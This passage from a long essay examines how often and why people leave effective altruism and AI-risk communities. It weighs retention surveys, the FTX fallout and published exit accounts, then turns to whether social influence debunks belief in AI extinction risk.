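This pattern fits the idea that friendships keep people in a movement as well as draw them into it. But Todd already expected social ties to matter most, and his final figures are judgements that he called "not especially robust". They also assume that the movement survives in roughly its current form, and he noted at the time that effective altruism had not yet been through a major public scandal.

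The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) made a more systematic attempt in 2021. It tried to trace 129 people who had attended its online conference the year before and had said they worked at an EA organisation. Matching email addresses and names showed that 70 per cent had since used one of CEA's services or answered the EA Survey. An employee checked the other 39 by hand, using LinkedIn, staff pages and personal knowledge. Sixteen were in the same job, five had found another EA job, and the employee knew that eight more were still involved. Three had never really been employees, and one could not be found. The remaining six, 4.7 per cent of the 129, seemed to have left, so CEA put retention at 95.3 per cent.

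That test is lenient, because reading a single EA Forum post while logged in was enough to count as retained. A former employee who came back only to read criticism of the movement would also have counted.

### From one year to five

CEA's retention figure of 95.3 per cent covers about one year. If the same share stays each year, 90.8 per cent (0.953²) remain after two years and 78.6 per cent (0.953⁵) after five, so about 21 per cent have left by then. This is slightly less than five times the annual loss of 4.7 per cent, because each year's loss applies only to the people who are still there.

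Todd's estimate of a 20 per cent loss over five years is equivalent to keeping 95.6 per cent each year, which agrees almost exactly with CEA's estimate. But CEA's figure depends on six people in a sample of 129, so the agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. A true annual loss of anything from about 2 to 10 per cent could easily have produced CEA's result. Over five years, those two rates compound to losses of about 10 and 41 per cent.

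Putting the main samples on the same five-year scale gives these figures:

| Who was followed | What counted as leaving | Observed loss | Five-year equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey respondents, 2014–2018 | Missing from the later survey | 40% in 4 years | 47% |
| Giving What We Can members, 2014 | Ceasing to donate | 5.8% in 1 year | 26% |
| Employees of EA organisations, 2020–2021 | No EA job and no sign of other involvement | 4.7% in 1 year | 21% |
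| All retreat guests, 2014–2020 | Doing less than keeping a giving pledge | 14% in 6 years | 12% |
| Retreat speakers, 2014–2020 | Doing less than keeping a giving pledge | 4% in 6 years | 3% |

Much of the variation in estimates of how many people leave comes from who was in each sample. The EA Survey includes people who once read a book and liked it, while the 24 speakers at a 2014 retreat had helped to build the movement. Twenty of them were working at EA organisations in 2020.

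The definition of leaving matters just as much. One effective altruist reviewed what had happened to 16 people he knew who had once given about half their income or made an equivalent sacrifice. Five years later, seven (44 per cent) no longer did. But most of the seven had dropped to giving about a tenth, and only about two of the 16 (12.5 per cent) had stopped altogether.

The conversion to five years also assumes that people leave at a constant rate, which is probably wrong. Those with the weakest attachment tend to leave first, so those who remain are less likely to leave. Todd guessed that the rate in years five to ten would be between half and three-quarters of the rate in the first five. Extrapolating a one-year figure for newcomers to a decade will therefore overstate their losses.

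### Churches, vegetarians and Freedom Summer

Todd's figure of a 20 per cent loss over five years is hard to judge without knowing what is normal. *Retention in EA*, a series written at CEA, compared it with figures for three other movements. Its author described the comparison as a day's work.

The first comparison was with former members of youth programmes at conservative Southern Baptist megachurches in the United States. Of those who had been most committed as teenagers, 42 per cent no longer reported high involvement when surveyed at ages 18 to 27. *Retention in EA* calculated that a loss of 14.5 per cent a year, or 54 per cent over five years, would produce this result. On that reading, effective altruism keeps its members much better than the churches do.

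A reader drew the opposite conclusion from the same survey, because the 42 per cent included people who had gone from high to moderate involvement. Only 8 per cent had fallen below moderate, which by the same method gives a loss of roughly 10 per cent over five years, half of Todd's figure. The author replied that moderate involvement meant little more than going to church once a month, and that the survey had recruited respondents through church mailing lists and Facebook groups, so it was unlikely to include people who had left completely. The reader also thought that Todd was measuring only complete departures, but Todd's final estimates included people who became less involved. The fairest comparison is therefore somewhere between the two, though it is not possible to tell where from the data.

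*Retention in EA* corrected its five-year dropout rate for vegetarians after publication. Its summary table gives 14 to 26 per cent, which would make vegetarians about as likely to stay as effective altruists. After a reader objected that this range looked too low, the author realised that these were annual rates, entered by mistake. The text now gives 53 to 77 per cent, which makes vegetarians considerably less likely to stay, but the table still shows the old numbers. The corrected range is based on an estimate that the average vegetarian lasts 3.9 to 7.2 years. Another reader pointed out that this average combines people who give up quickly with others who remain vegetarian for decades, so the typical vegetarian may give up sooner than the average suggests.

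Freedom Summer was a 1964 project in which volunteers, mostly college students, went to Mississippi to register Black voters and faced severe violence. Ninety per cent of the volunteers did some civil rights work within the next five years. *Retention in EA* treated this as an annual retention rate, which gives a loss of 41 per cent over five years. But 48 per cent were active in some social movement twenty years later, which is equivalent to losing about 17 per cent every five years. Some volunteers may have stopped civil rights work because they felt the movement had achieved its main aims once Congress passed the major civil rights laws, a reason that doesn't yet apply to people working to prevent extinction from AI.

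The author's best guess was that effective altruism is slightly above average at keeping its most engaged members. The evidence doesn't contradict this, but a different definition of leaving could reverse the ranking in the church and civil rights cases.

### What people say about those who left

CEA also interviewed about twenty people whom its staff thought well informed about retention, and asked why highly engaged members leave. Eleven said that people could not find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned poor cultural fit, personal conflict or disagreement about causes, seven a major life event after which the person never came back, and five burnout or poor mental health. Only one of those nine mentioned disagreement about causes, according to a breakdown requested by a reader. Several interviewees said that there is rarely a single reason, and one thought that some personal conflict almost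 always plays a part.

Friends and community were the most common reason given for staying, with twelve mentions, twice as many as moral motivation. This fits Lofland and Stark's conversion model, which emphasizes social bonds with members.

The EA Survey of 2019 put a similar question to far more people. Of 1,553 respondents, 27 per cent knew somebody who had once been engaged in effective altruism and no longer was. Among those who knew more than ten effective altruists well enough to ask a favour, the share was 72 per cent. Respondents could tick several reasons why their acquaintance had lost interest:

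| Reason | Share ticking it |
|---|---|
| Lack of interest in the ideas, or of motivation | 31% |
| Bad experiences with other effective altruists | 30% |
| No concrete opportunities to put the ideas into practice | 28% |
| No friends or community interested in EA | 25% |
| A change in life circumstances | 21% |

The reason in the first row comes closest to a loss of belief, and it only narrowly tops the list. It covers both people who have decided that EA's reasoning is mistaken and people who still accept the reasoning but can no longer bring themselves to act on it. For acquaintances who had been at the highest level of engagement, respondents were much less likely to tick this reason and more likely to tick bad experiences or changed circumstances, or to say they didn't know.

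About 18 per cent of respondents said their own interest had fallen over the previous year, and the most common reason they gave was that they had become too busy. Of those who gave a reason, about 12 per cent said their priorities among causes differed from the movement's, and 10 per cent felt they had already learned what they could from it.

Loss of belief therefore rarely seems to be the main reason people leave, at least among those who had been deeply involved. Of the usual signs of deconversion, distress and complaints about other members come up more often in these answers than doubt. But nearly all the answers come from people who stayed, who may not know why others left. A member who has decided the whole project is mistaken might find it easier to tell friends that work has been busy. Friends who still believe may also prefer an explanation that doesn't call the ideas into question.

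People may not describe even their own departures accurately at first. The researcher who made the 60 per cent estimate thought that most reasons for leaving were mundane, such as a new job, a move or a baby, and gave his own drift away from the atheist movement as an example of fading interest. When a reader asked whether his beliefs had changed, he said they had to some extent, because he no longer thought it important to reduce the influence of religion. Another former atheist activist, whose departure would have looked the same in a membership count, replied that their own values had not changed and that effective altruism had served those values better.

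People who have left effective altruism have proved difficult to interview. A student who interviewed 18 effective altruists for an undergraduate thesis asked them to suggest people who had withdrawn or left. Only two of those suggested agreed to an interview, and both were still substantially involved.

### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, a scandal that Todd's estimates had left out. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist and one of the movement's largest funders, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The collapse gave members a moral reason to leave that was unrelated to whether AI is dangerous.

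Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that in December 2022 about half of respondents said the collapse of FTX had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, its leaders or its norms. Satisfaction with the community fell only slightly at first. According to *EA Survey 2022*, the average on a ten-point scale was 7.26 in 2020 and 6.95 among people who answered after the collapse.

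*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reported a further survey of 398 people, taken between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Average satisfaction had fallen to 6.77. Compared with a year earlier, 39 per cent of respondents were less engaged and 29 per cent were more engaged. The most common change in behaviour, reported by 31 per cent, was to stop referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Far fewer had stopped going to events (5.5 per cent), working on any EA project (4.3 per cent) or donating (2.5 per cent).

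The researchers acknowledged that people who had left in disgust were unlikely to fill in the questionnaire, so the true losses were probably larger. Still, the answers show people who stopped calling themselves effective altruists but kept the movement's ideas.

Of the 304 people who explained why they were dissatisfied, 13 per cent named FTX as a very important reason. More named the way the movement chooses its causes (22 per cent), its leadership (20 per cent), or problems of diversity and fairness (19 per cent). Sixteen per cent objected strongly to its focus on AI, extinction risks and the long-term future. Members who left over this focus may never have believed in AI extinction risk, so leaving would not mean they had lost that belief.

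Survey respondents also remembered being less satisfied than they had reported at the time. Among those whom the researchers could match with their earlier answers, average satisfaction just after the collapse had been 7.4, but a year later they recalled it as 6.9. This may be retrospective reconstruction, in which later disappointment changes the memory. The researchers suggest instead that people were thinking of a time some weeks or months after the collapse, when they had learned more about what had happened. Either way, a leaver's account of when they became dissatisfied could easily be wrong by months.

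### Signs of recovery, and a dispute about them

By the 2024 EA Survey, average satisfaction was back to 7.11. In that survey, 85.9 per cent of respondents thought it likely that they would still be involved in three years, close to the 84.1 per cent in *EA Survey 2022*. These are forecasts by people who had already stayed through the scandal. How highly they rated AI as a cause made little difference to whether they expected to stay.

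*CEA is growing again* (Li, 2026) reported that the number of people using CEA's programmes rose by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. Attendance at EA Global conferences, for example, rose from 2,294 to 2,943. These figures measure participation, not retention, so they can rise even when many people leave, as long as more people join.

In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026), a former CEA staff member, argues that the movement is dying as a community despite its growth, because experienced members no longer take part and often call themselves only "EA-adjacent". None of the long-standing effective altruists hbesceli knows belongs to a local group, and only a handful are active on the EA Forum. hbesceli suggests this is because CEA's programmes exist to move people towards high-impact jobs and have little to offer anyone who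 already has one.

This evidence comes from one person's acquaintances, but the 2024 survey partly supports it. Respondents who joined before 2010 rated the community 6.25 out of ten on average, while those who joined in 2024 rated it 7.55. If hbesceli is right, many veterans have stopped belonging to the community but kept their beliefs and their jobs. Todd's definition would not count them as dropouts.

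### Leaving AI safety work

No one appears to have published how often people leave AI safety work, or how many stop believing in AI extinction risk. The nearest figures are for graduates of training programmes. *Where do AI Safety fellows go?* examined the online profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found that about 80 per cent were working in AI safety. MATS gives the same share for its alumni in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*.

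Converting either figure to an annual rate requires knowing how long ago people finished. If the typical graduate had finished two years earlier, 80 per cent would mean that about a tenth left each year, but if it had been six months, the annual loss would be over a third. Some of the other fifth may also never have found a job in the field, rather than having left one.

The 647 profiles probably also overstate the share of fellows who stay in AI safety. They cover only a third to a half of the programmes' alumni, because the author could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. A reader noted that the collection had 218 people from MATS, which claims more than twice as many, and suspected that those who had moved into other work were less likely to list the fellowship. The author used AI tools and quick personal judgement to decide who counted as working in AI safety, and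 described the result as a rough indication. The author lists how many fellows remain after one, two or three years as an open question.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety?*, an August 2026 essay, cites a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Fifty-nine per cent reported burnout, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be representative, and people think about leaving a job much more often than they leave one.

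The essay also describes someone who came to a summer residency in the Bay Area almost certain they would make a major life change to work on AI safety. This person already found it hard to separate work from private life, and in the Bay Area AI safety came up over lunch, at home with housemates and at parties. They burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career and gave up some of the AI safety work they had been doing before. The essay does not mention any change in their view of the danger. In the 1965 model, daily contact with committed members turns belief into full commitment, but here it seems to have helped drive a believer away.

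## What published exit accounts say, and how far to trust them

The person who burned out in the Bay Area appears in that essay only secondhand. Others who left have published their own accounts, which include events and reasons that no survey records. Scholars of new religions have argued for decades about whether to believe such accounts.

### The dispute over former members

In 1994 Bryan Wilson, a leading sociologist of sects, wrote that neither researchers nor courts could readily treat an apostate as a reliable source. He expected people who had turned against their old group to be biased, to present themselves as victims who had become crusaders, and to embellish their grievances for journalists. Wilson cited no evidence for this, and Scientology, which has many hostile former members, published his statement in a booklet.

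Kent and Swanson (2017), in *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members*, trace Wilson's view to work from the late 1970s by David Bromley and his colleagues, who called leavers' stories "atrocity tales". Bromley's group studied how parents and officials used the stories against new religions, and considered it irrelevant whether the stories were true. They had some reason to be suspicious, because parents were paying "deprogrammers" to take their adult children out of these groups, often by force, and some deprogrammers pressed the people they removed to denounce the group afterwards.

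A few sociologists objected at the time. James Beckford thought it indefensible either to rely on former members alone or to assume they had nothing to tell. Robert Balch, who had observed the UFO group, wondered whether reporters with Bromley's approach would ever have uncovered Watergate. In 1993 Balch and a student watched a research team study the Church Universal and Triumphant, a new religion. The team had no plan to interview former members, but near the end a chance conversation led some of the team to a meeting with about thirty of them. The team did not follow up the former members' allegations or include them in the published study.

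Kent and Swanson tested Wilson's rule on two legal disputes. In a British case decided in 1995, a grandmother sought custody of her grandchild, whose mother belonged to the Children of God, a sect later known as The Family. The judge, Alan Ward, knew that anti-cult campaigners were helping the grandmother and was on guard against exaggeration, especially from the founder's granddaughter, who had left the group, had an uncertain psychiatric history and was close to people who wanted to destroy it. He could hardly believe her description of an exorcism until he read what seemed to be the group's own transcript and found that she had understated what happened.

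Current members were much less reliable. In a video made for an Australian court, one man talked about the land "that we live on", though he lived elsewhere. In another, someone asked a group of children whether they had heard of "silence restriction", a punishment that forbade a child to speak, and a boy who had been through it kept quiet.

The other dispute concerned the Gentle Wind Project, a group in Maine that sold "healing instruments". Two people who had spent 17 years in the group wrote online that it had never done the scientific studies it advertised and had misused money. The group sued them twice. A court dismissed the first suit, and the second ended in a settlement that let the critics keep their website. Kent and Swanson treat the settlement as a sign that the critics were right, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. People settle for many reasons, and one of the group's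 leaders said she had run out of strength and money. A separate agreement with the state of Maine is much better evidence, because it recorded that the group's leaders had misrepresented the instruments as scientifically proven and had lent charitable funds to an officer's brother.

One good witness is enough to refute a rule as absolute as Wilson's, but two cases cannot show how often leavers tell the truth. Both groups also had a great deal to hide, which gave their members a strong reason to lie, whereas members of an EA dinner club have much less to protect. Kent also has a stake in the dispute, because other scholars had criticised his research on Scientology for using former members' testimony. He and Swanson also make a mistake that favours their side. Ward complained that one witness lapsed into "unconvincing histrionics", and they describe this witness as a current member of The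 Family, although he had testified for the grandmother.

Going beyond single cases, a Spanish team questioned 101 people who said they had left abusive groups. Those who had left after counselling, or against their will, reported about as much abuse as those who had left on their own. Contact with a cult-awareness association made no difference either. If campaigners were teaching leavers what to complain about, the people they had helped should have reported more abuse. But everyone in the sample already considered their old group abusive, so the findings can't be generalized to leavers who don't.

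Ward's method is more useful than a general verdict on whether to trust leavers. He compared testimony with documents and noticed when a witness passed up an easy chance to make the group look worse. For AI risk communities, this suggests trusting dated, checkable events more than explanations of motive. A job, a hospital stay or a workplace rule leaves evidence that other people can check. A leaver's beliefs about what her colleagues secretly wanted are much weaker evidence, and so is a loyal member's theory about why she left.

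### Jessica Taylor and her former colleagues

Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) drew the most detailed replies of these accounts. Taylor turned down a better-paid job at Google to work as a researcher at MIRI, where she stayed from 2015 to 2017. She also went to events around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). She wrote in response to Zoe Curzi's account of Leverage, and argued that most of what people found alarming about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

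Taylor enjoyed the work at first and still considers some of it her best. She writes that in 2017 the leaders came to expect human-level AI much sooner, and MIRI became secretive. Researchers were not to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing a forecast of when such AI would arrive, arguing that open discussion might bring it closer. Most of her social life was within the community, and she grew distant from family and old friends. That October, after losing sleep and taking psychedelic drugs, she had a psychotic episode in which she believed she had destroyed parts of the world. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital, then two in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months afterward.

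Soares, who was also at MIRI, replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but thought she had misunderstood some of their conversations. She had said he often talked about a plan in which a narrow AI would help create a digital copy of a human mind, so that a small group could take control of the world. Soares said this had been his best concrete idea at the time, but he had never had much confidence in it, and by "we" he had meant humanity rather than MIRI. Taylor thanked him and added a link to his correction. Both could be honest, since Taylor could have remembered his words accurately but misunderstood whom he meant by "we".

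Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, accepted that Taylor and several others had become psychotic but disagreed with her about the cause. In a reply below Taylor's post, he argued that most of them had been involved with one of two dissident circles. One had formed around a former head of MIRI who now criticised it, and Alexander thought that this man's ideas, together with drugs, had made people paranoid. He admitted that he had no hard evidence for all of this. After speaking to the man, Alexander added in an update that they agreed there had been a cluster of related cases in one part of the community around 2017, but still disagreed about the man's influence.

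Many readers had already made up their minds by the time Taylor replied to Alexander. In *Occupational Infohazards*, a follow-up from December 2021, she reported that her post had scored above 200 in readers' votes before he commented. It had since fallen to 61, while his comment stood at 382. She answered Alexander point by point, saying that she had taken psychedelics before she knew the man well, and that the friends who sent her to hospital had been in touch with him when they decided to do it. Other people could confirm those events. Her theory that the cause was her job, which required her to think seriously about AI torturing vast numbers of people, is an interpretation, as is Alexander's. She also estimated who had influenced her most, but called the estimate highly uncertain.

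After a pseudonymous commenter made harsher claims about CFAR, other people from the organization joined the discussion. A former employee who had run its main workshops found some of the claims believable and others baffling. This employee said that working there had not cut them off from outside friends, and that those friendships had grown stronger. A colleague who worked there from 2016 to 2020 called several of the claims flatly false and knew of no staff member who had ever had a psychotic episode. Someone who had worked for both CFAR and MIRI, and had not much enjoyed either, was confident that Leverage had done more widespread harm, of a different kind.

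These replies make it hard to accept the worst descriptions of CFAR as typical, but they are weaker evidence that nothing like that happened, because people tend to behave better in front of anyone likely to object. When a reader raised this possibility, the workshop organiser agreed and recalled someone in the community who never seemed to misbehave badly while the organiser was watching. A person's report that they never saw something is therefore good evidence about a rule that applied to all staff, but poor evidence about private conversations.

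In a comment after leaving MIRI, Taylor still called AI risk a real problem in the long term, but she thought many people were frightening themselves with the idea that the world would end soon, and that this was wrong and bad for their health. She had doubted the short forecasts while she worked at MIRI, so that doubt did not begin when she left. She also wrote that she was not sad to have chosen MIRI over Google, the sort of concession that made Ward trust a witness more.

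### Doubts about the movement's new priorities

Several people left effective altruism after its focus moved away from what had drawn them to it. In *Why I'm leaving*, MRo (2024) described growing apart from the movement. MRo had admired its use of science to help all living beings, but came to see it as preferring research on how possible technologies might affect hypothetical beings. MRo argued that a movement "loses its soul" when it keeps accepting smaller chances of success for a larger imagined effect. MRo planned to keep donating and supporting effective projects, but without the effective altruist label.

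The farewell mentions hardly any events, and one reader fairly complained that it repeated familiar conclusions without giving the experience behind them. The farewell can't show whether the movement's concrete projects had become less important or only less visible to MRo, who was careful to make that distinction. But it is a usable record of why one person lost enthusiasm. MRo had rarely posted on the forum and later deactivated the account, so had little to gain from writing it.

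The former One for the World employee who spoke to mathbabe was more scathing. They had come to think that work on the far future gave clever people an excuse to discuss interesting philosophical questions and call it a job. They described senior figures who had assistants collect their laundry to save time for AI, and they objected to career advice that left no room for love, art or community. Some of this is hearsay. The host also had strong views. She suggested that the movement was distracting Washington from present-day problems with AI, and she asked the interviewee to expand on the word "cult", which the interviewee had used when they first met. Her sympathy with the interviewee may have made the account harsher.

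The most informative passage is about the interviewee's own work recruiting students to One for the World's pledge. These students often cancelled once the money began to leave their bank accounts, because they had never felt much connection to the pledge. University EA groups won over only a few students, but those few would reorganise their whole careers. The two groups of students are close to Lofland and Stark's verbal and total converts, and the interviewee, who had recruited the first kind, was uneasy about how other people recruited the second. The interviewee had nothing to gain by admitting that their employer's model worked less well than the organisation had hoped, so this admission is more credible than the remarks about brainwashing.

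A frequent EA Forum contributor who wrote as JWS left mainly over philosophy. In *On Stepping away from the Forum and "EA"*, apparently written in 2025, JWS rejected the idea that morality means producing the best outcome for the world as a whole, and held that people owe special duties to those close to them. JWS also thought that deep uncertainty about the distant future defeats most practical arguments for trying to shape it, and had argued against the "overwhelming importance" of AI safety in an earlier series of posts. Reading the forum no longer made JWS happy, and JWS had no close friends in the movement to lose.

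JWS left effective altruism but kept the Giving What We Can pledge and was working more on AI safety than before, while holding what JWS called unorthodox positions. If a survey's only question had been whether JWS was still an effective altruist, the answer would not have shown this.

None of these three describes having believed in AI extinction risk and then giving it up, so it would be misleading to count them as people who stopped fearing AI. MRo never discusses AI by name, and the interviewee admitted to knowing very little about AI safety. JWS considered the stakes of AI very high but the evidence too thin to decide between rival theories of what would happen. Their priorities had stayed fairly steady while the movement's changed.

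### Leaving while still afraid of AI

A campaigner for PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, left the EA Forum for nearly the opposite reason. The campaigner believed that AI companies were building something that might end the world, and that effective altruists who worked for them, or stayed friends with people who did, were complicit. After years of telling others that they could not change an AI company from within, the campaigner realised that trying to change effective altruism from within was the same mistake. The campaigner said in a furious farewell that they would no longer go to parties where people from AI companies felt welcome, and would deal with effective altruists only as individuals or on PauseAI's terms.

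Some readers thought this unfair. One had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of the campaigner's earlier writing, and did not want to be dismissed with everyone else. Another cited a survey of forum users in which 13 per cent wanted human-level AI never to be built, 26 per cent wanted some kind of pause now, and only 5 per cent wanted to speed up. A third replied that the survey missed the point, because the complaint was about people who agreed that AI could kill everyone and still took a salary from the companies or kept up friendships there. Someone who supports a pause can do both. To test the complaint, researchers would have to compare what members believe with where they and their friends work.

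Another writer left both the rationalists and the effective altruists some time after the scenario *AI 2027* appeared. He didn't know how likely AI was to turn on humanity or fall into the wrong hands, but he didn't consider the risk negligible. He also feared that people were already building systems that could suffer. But he had concluded that most members cared mainly about money and living forever, citing the many who had joined Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A woman he met through a dating app told him she thought AI was dangerous but wanted a job at Anthropic anyway, to secure her share of the future.

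The writer may have reported that conversation accurately, but one conversation cannot establish the motives of several thousand people. A reader objected that most effective altruists work on other causes, usually for low pay. The writer's description of his own departure is easier to accept. After he left every group chat connected with the two communities and ended many friendships, his shoulders relaxed and his hands stopped shaking. He felt this relief even though he still thought AI was dangerous.

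Both of these people disaffiliated without deconverting, at least as far as AI is concerned. For the campaigner, belief in the danger was itself the reason to leave. Anyone who thinks a technology may kill everybody has a strong reason to avoid people who help build it, while a member who thinks the danger is remote has less reason to mind a friend taking a job at an AI company. Where a community has close ties to AI companies, some of its most convinced members may therefore be the most likely to leave. The Lofland–Stark model has no obvious place for a belief that destroys friendships between members.

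### Scoring the six accounts

Streib and Keller's five criteria give a rough way to compare the accounts. "Lost purpose" here stands for their criterion about religious experience, which only partly applies to AI risk communities.

| Account | Doubt | Moral criticism | Distress | Withdrawal | Lost purpose | Belief in danger from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | About how soon AI will come | Strong | Severe | Yes | Partly | Kept, as a long-term risk |
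| MRo | About speculative causes | Strong | Slight | Yes | Slight | Never stated |
| mathbabe interviewee | About work on the far future | Strong | Slight | Yes | Partly | Apparently never held |
| JWS | About EA's moral theory | Some | Slight | Yes | No | Unclear |
| PauseAI campaigner | About reform from within | Strong | Anger | Yes | No | Kept, firmly |
| Writer who left the group chats | About members' motives | Strong | Considerable | Yes | Yes | Kept, odds unknown |

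Nobody has set how many of the five criteria a story must meet to count as a deconversion. The campaigner plainly meets three (moral criticism, distress and withdrawal) but is as frightened of AI as anyone in these communities. Counting criteria would therefore classify the campaigner as a deconvert despite no loss of belief in the danger. The criteria make sense only once we decide which belief we are asking about. The campaigner lost faith only in effective altruism as a way of dealing with AI, while MRo lost faith in the movement's way of choosing causes.

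Every account contains moral criticism, as Colin Campbell's view of moral outrage would predict. But the writers were addressing the people they were leaving, which probably made criticism more likely. People who left mainly for personal reasons, such as a new baby, would also have little to post, so the published accounts may overrepresent moral objections.

Taylor, the campaigner and the writer who left the group chats all kept the belief but ended their membership, so they belong with the worried teacher in the table that crosses belief with membership. MRo and the interviewee don't fit in the table, because they give no sign of ever having held the belief. JWS could go in either box for people whose membership has ended. Nobody clearly belongs with the analyst who decided that the danger was exaggerated and drifted away.

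No one in these accounts closely matches the organiser who lost the belief and kept hosting dinners for his friends, either. The nearest is the mathbabe interviewee, who remained on good terms with everyone from work and was expecting one former colleague to come and stay. But that interviewee had given up on effective altruism, not on a belief about AI, and thought the friendships had lasted partly because the job was at the edge of the movement. *Why I quit effective altruism* is another partial match. Its writer announced on Facebook that they had quit because they no longer thought the movement cared enough about the truth, then recorded a podcast in which they and a friend tried to convert each other. The friend agreed that leaving was right for the writer, but stayed in. The friendship evidently survived, though the lost belief was again about the movement.

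People like the organiser probably exist, but they are hard to find in exit accounts because they haven't left. Members who stop believing but still enjoy the group's company also have good reason not to publish their loss of belief.

### People who leave without writing about it

Ward heard expert evidence that most former members of The Family looked back "more in sorrow than in anger", while a vocal minority were deeply hostile. Introvigne's survey of New Acropolis similarly found that most former members were ordinary leave-takers. If the same pattern holds in AI risk communities, the six people in the table are unrepresentative of other former members. They are fluent writers or speakers, most have a grievance, and they still cared enough about their old community to explain themselves to it or warn others.

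Comments offer some evidence about people who leave more quietly. After MRo's farewell, someone who organised effective altruist groups commented that several people often told them the same thing. *The ones that walk away*, published in January 2023, is an invented conversation in which Alice tells Bob that she still believes in the movement's causes and would work for its organisations, but will stop going to its events. She has noticed herself defending bad arguments on Twitter because they came from her own side. Bob asks whether she will do less good without the community. Alice says this sounds like telling a believer that leaving a particular church means abandoning God.

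Several readers recognised themselves in Alice. One had taken a year away without knowing whether they would return, and another had just done much the same for a couple of months. Neither break would have produced a farewell post, and a survey taken during either one would have counted that person as lost. In *There and back again*, LotteG (2024) described discovering effective altruism as a first-year student in 2016, leaving and later coming back. It was LotteG's first post on the forum, and it would not have appeared without a week that encouraged people to share unfinished drafts.

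A farewell to a website can also look more final than it is. In a post about leaving the EA Forum, habryka named several users whose conversations had nearly always been worthwhile and urged the forum's staff to become independent. Closing an account is a dated, checkable event, but by itself it does not show whether someone has left the movement, lost a belief or just wants fewer arguments online.

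Some kinds of leaver probably publish accounts less often than others. A person who still fears AI has a strong reason to publish, since a harsh parting statement might change what the remaining members do. A person who has decided that the danger was exaggerated may find the subject boring, and would be writing for an audience that mostly disagrees. The absence of anyone like the analyst from these six accounts is therefore very weak evidence that few people lose the belief.

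Other people stay quiet because they are afraid. Taylor waited about four years to publish her account, partly because she feared how people would respond. She later said that someone from a funding organisation had told her that her research group would be more likely to get money if she wrote fewer accusatory posts, though she was not sure she believed it. Published accounts may therefore include too many angry people and still leave out some of the worst experiences.

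Departures also change the mix of opinions in the group that remains. One of Alice's readers shared her disappointment but planned to stay, because leaving would speed the movement's drift towards what they both disliked. If people who distrust AI companies keep leaving, surveys of those who remain will show steadily more positive views of the companies, even if nobody changes their mind.

A better sample would start from a list made before anyone left, like the one CEA used to trace employees of EA organisations. If the six who seemed to have left agreed to interviews, researchers would learn more about ordinary leaving from them than from six more farewell posts.

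## Whether the way people come to a belief counts against it

Jessica Taylor and the PauseAI campaigner both still thought AI was dangerous after they left their communities. A critic might ask how they came to think so in the first place. If the answer is that their friends thought so, the critic might see no reason to take the belief seriously. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it attacks a belief by explaining where it came from. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

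1. Many people accept AI extinction risk because of friends and immersion in a community.
2. Those influences would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. A belief that comes from such influences is unjustified.
4. Therefore these people's belief is unjustified.

Even if every premise of the argument against the belief is true, AI could still cause human extinction. Someone who expects rain because a coin landed heads has no good reason to expect it, but it may still rain.

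### Critics who argue this way

Few critics state the whole argument. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a debate speech, comes close when it says that fears about AI are "better understood from a sociological perspective". But the speech also calls the evidence for the danger negligible, and its sociological explanation depends on that claim. If a belief has no good evidence behind it, something else must explain why people hold it, but that explanation cannot show that the evidence is missing.

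*Dispatches from the present*, a magazine essay in The Point, criticizes the believers themselves. Its author dislikes Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and writes, "I am disinclined to trust bad novelists." The essay also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried's generous funding of research on AI risk. The remark about novelists is at least partly a joke. The point about funding deserves more attention, since funders influence which questions researchers study, but neither explains how anyone came to believe in the danger.

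The forecaster Sempere (2023) makes a more careful version of the argument in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. Sempere takes the risk seriously, putting the chance of catastrophe at around 10 per cent, but objects to estimates such as 80 per cent by 2070. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates, and Sempere suspects that leaders there treat a high estimate as a sign of rationality, which gives newcomers a reason to agree. Sempere argues that isolating people from their usual surroundings "works for many types of beliefs, not just true ones", but uses this second premise only to lower very high estimates.

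AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a different kind of criticism, that effective altruists have "a narrow view of human reason" that comes from decision theory and economics. Effective altruists would have to answer this by defending their reasoning, regardless of who taught it to them.

### Friends who press and friends who inform

The first premise is true of some people, but nobody knows how many. The surveys on personal contact measure involvement in effective altruism, not belief about AI. People such as Max Nadeau, Hinton and Bengio came to worry about AI mainly in other ways.

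Whether the second premise holds depends on what the friends do. Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*, write that people will join a religion, adopt a cultural taste or take part in an association when people they know ask them to, because they value the relationship and want to conform. A friend who recruits someone this way could have done the same for any cause. Sempere quotes a co-founder of CFAR, who had left the organisation, describing a usually hidden aim of its workshops as luring people into being scared about AI. That would be pressure, though the co-founder was looking back after changing their mind, and other former staff have disputed some of the harshest claims about CFAR.

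Friends and acquaintances also pass on arguments, which people can examine for years afterwards. In *Will AI end everything?*, a talk in Oakland, Katja Grace recalled her first day in America in 2008. Anna Salamon, a stranger who had agreed to look after her for a couple of days, explained AI risk and said that Grace should stop what she was doing and work on it. Despite Salamon's hospitality, Grace wasn't convinced. She said she would think about it, and was still doing so when she gave the talk.

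An influence can cause a belief and also justify it. In *You just believe that because* (2010), the philosopher Roger White believes that his friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory explains the belief and is a good reason for it. Similarly, a woman may believe that AI is dangerous because a friend showed her a worrying test result.

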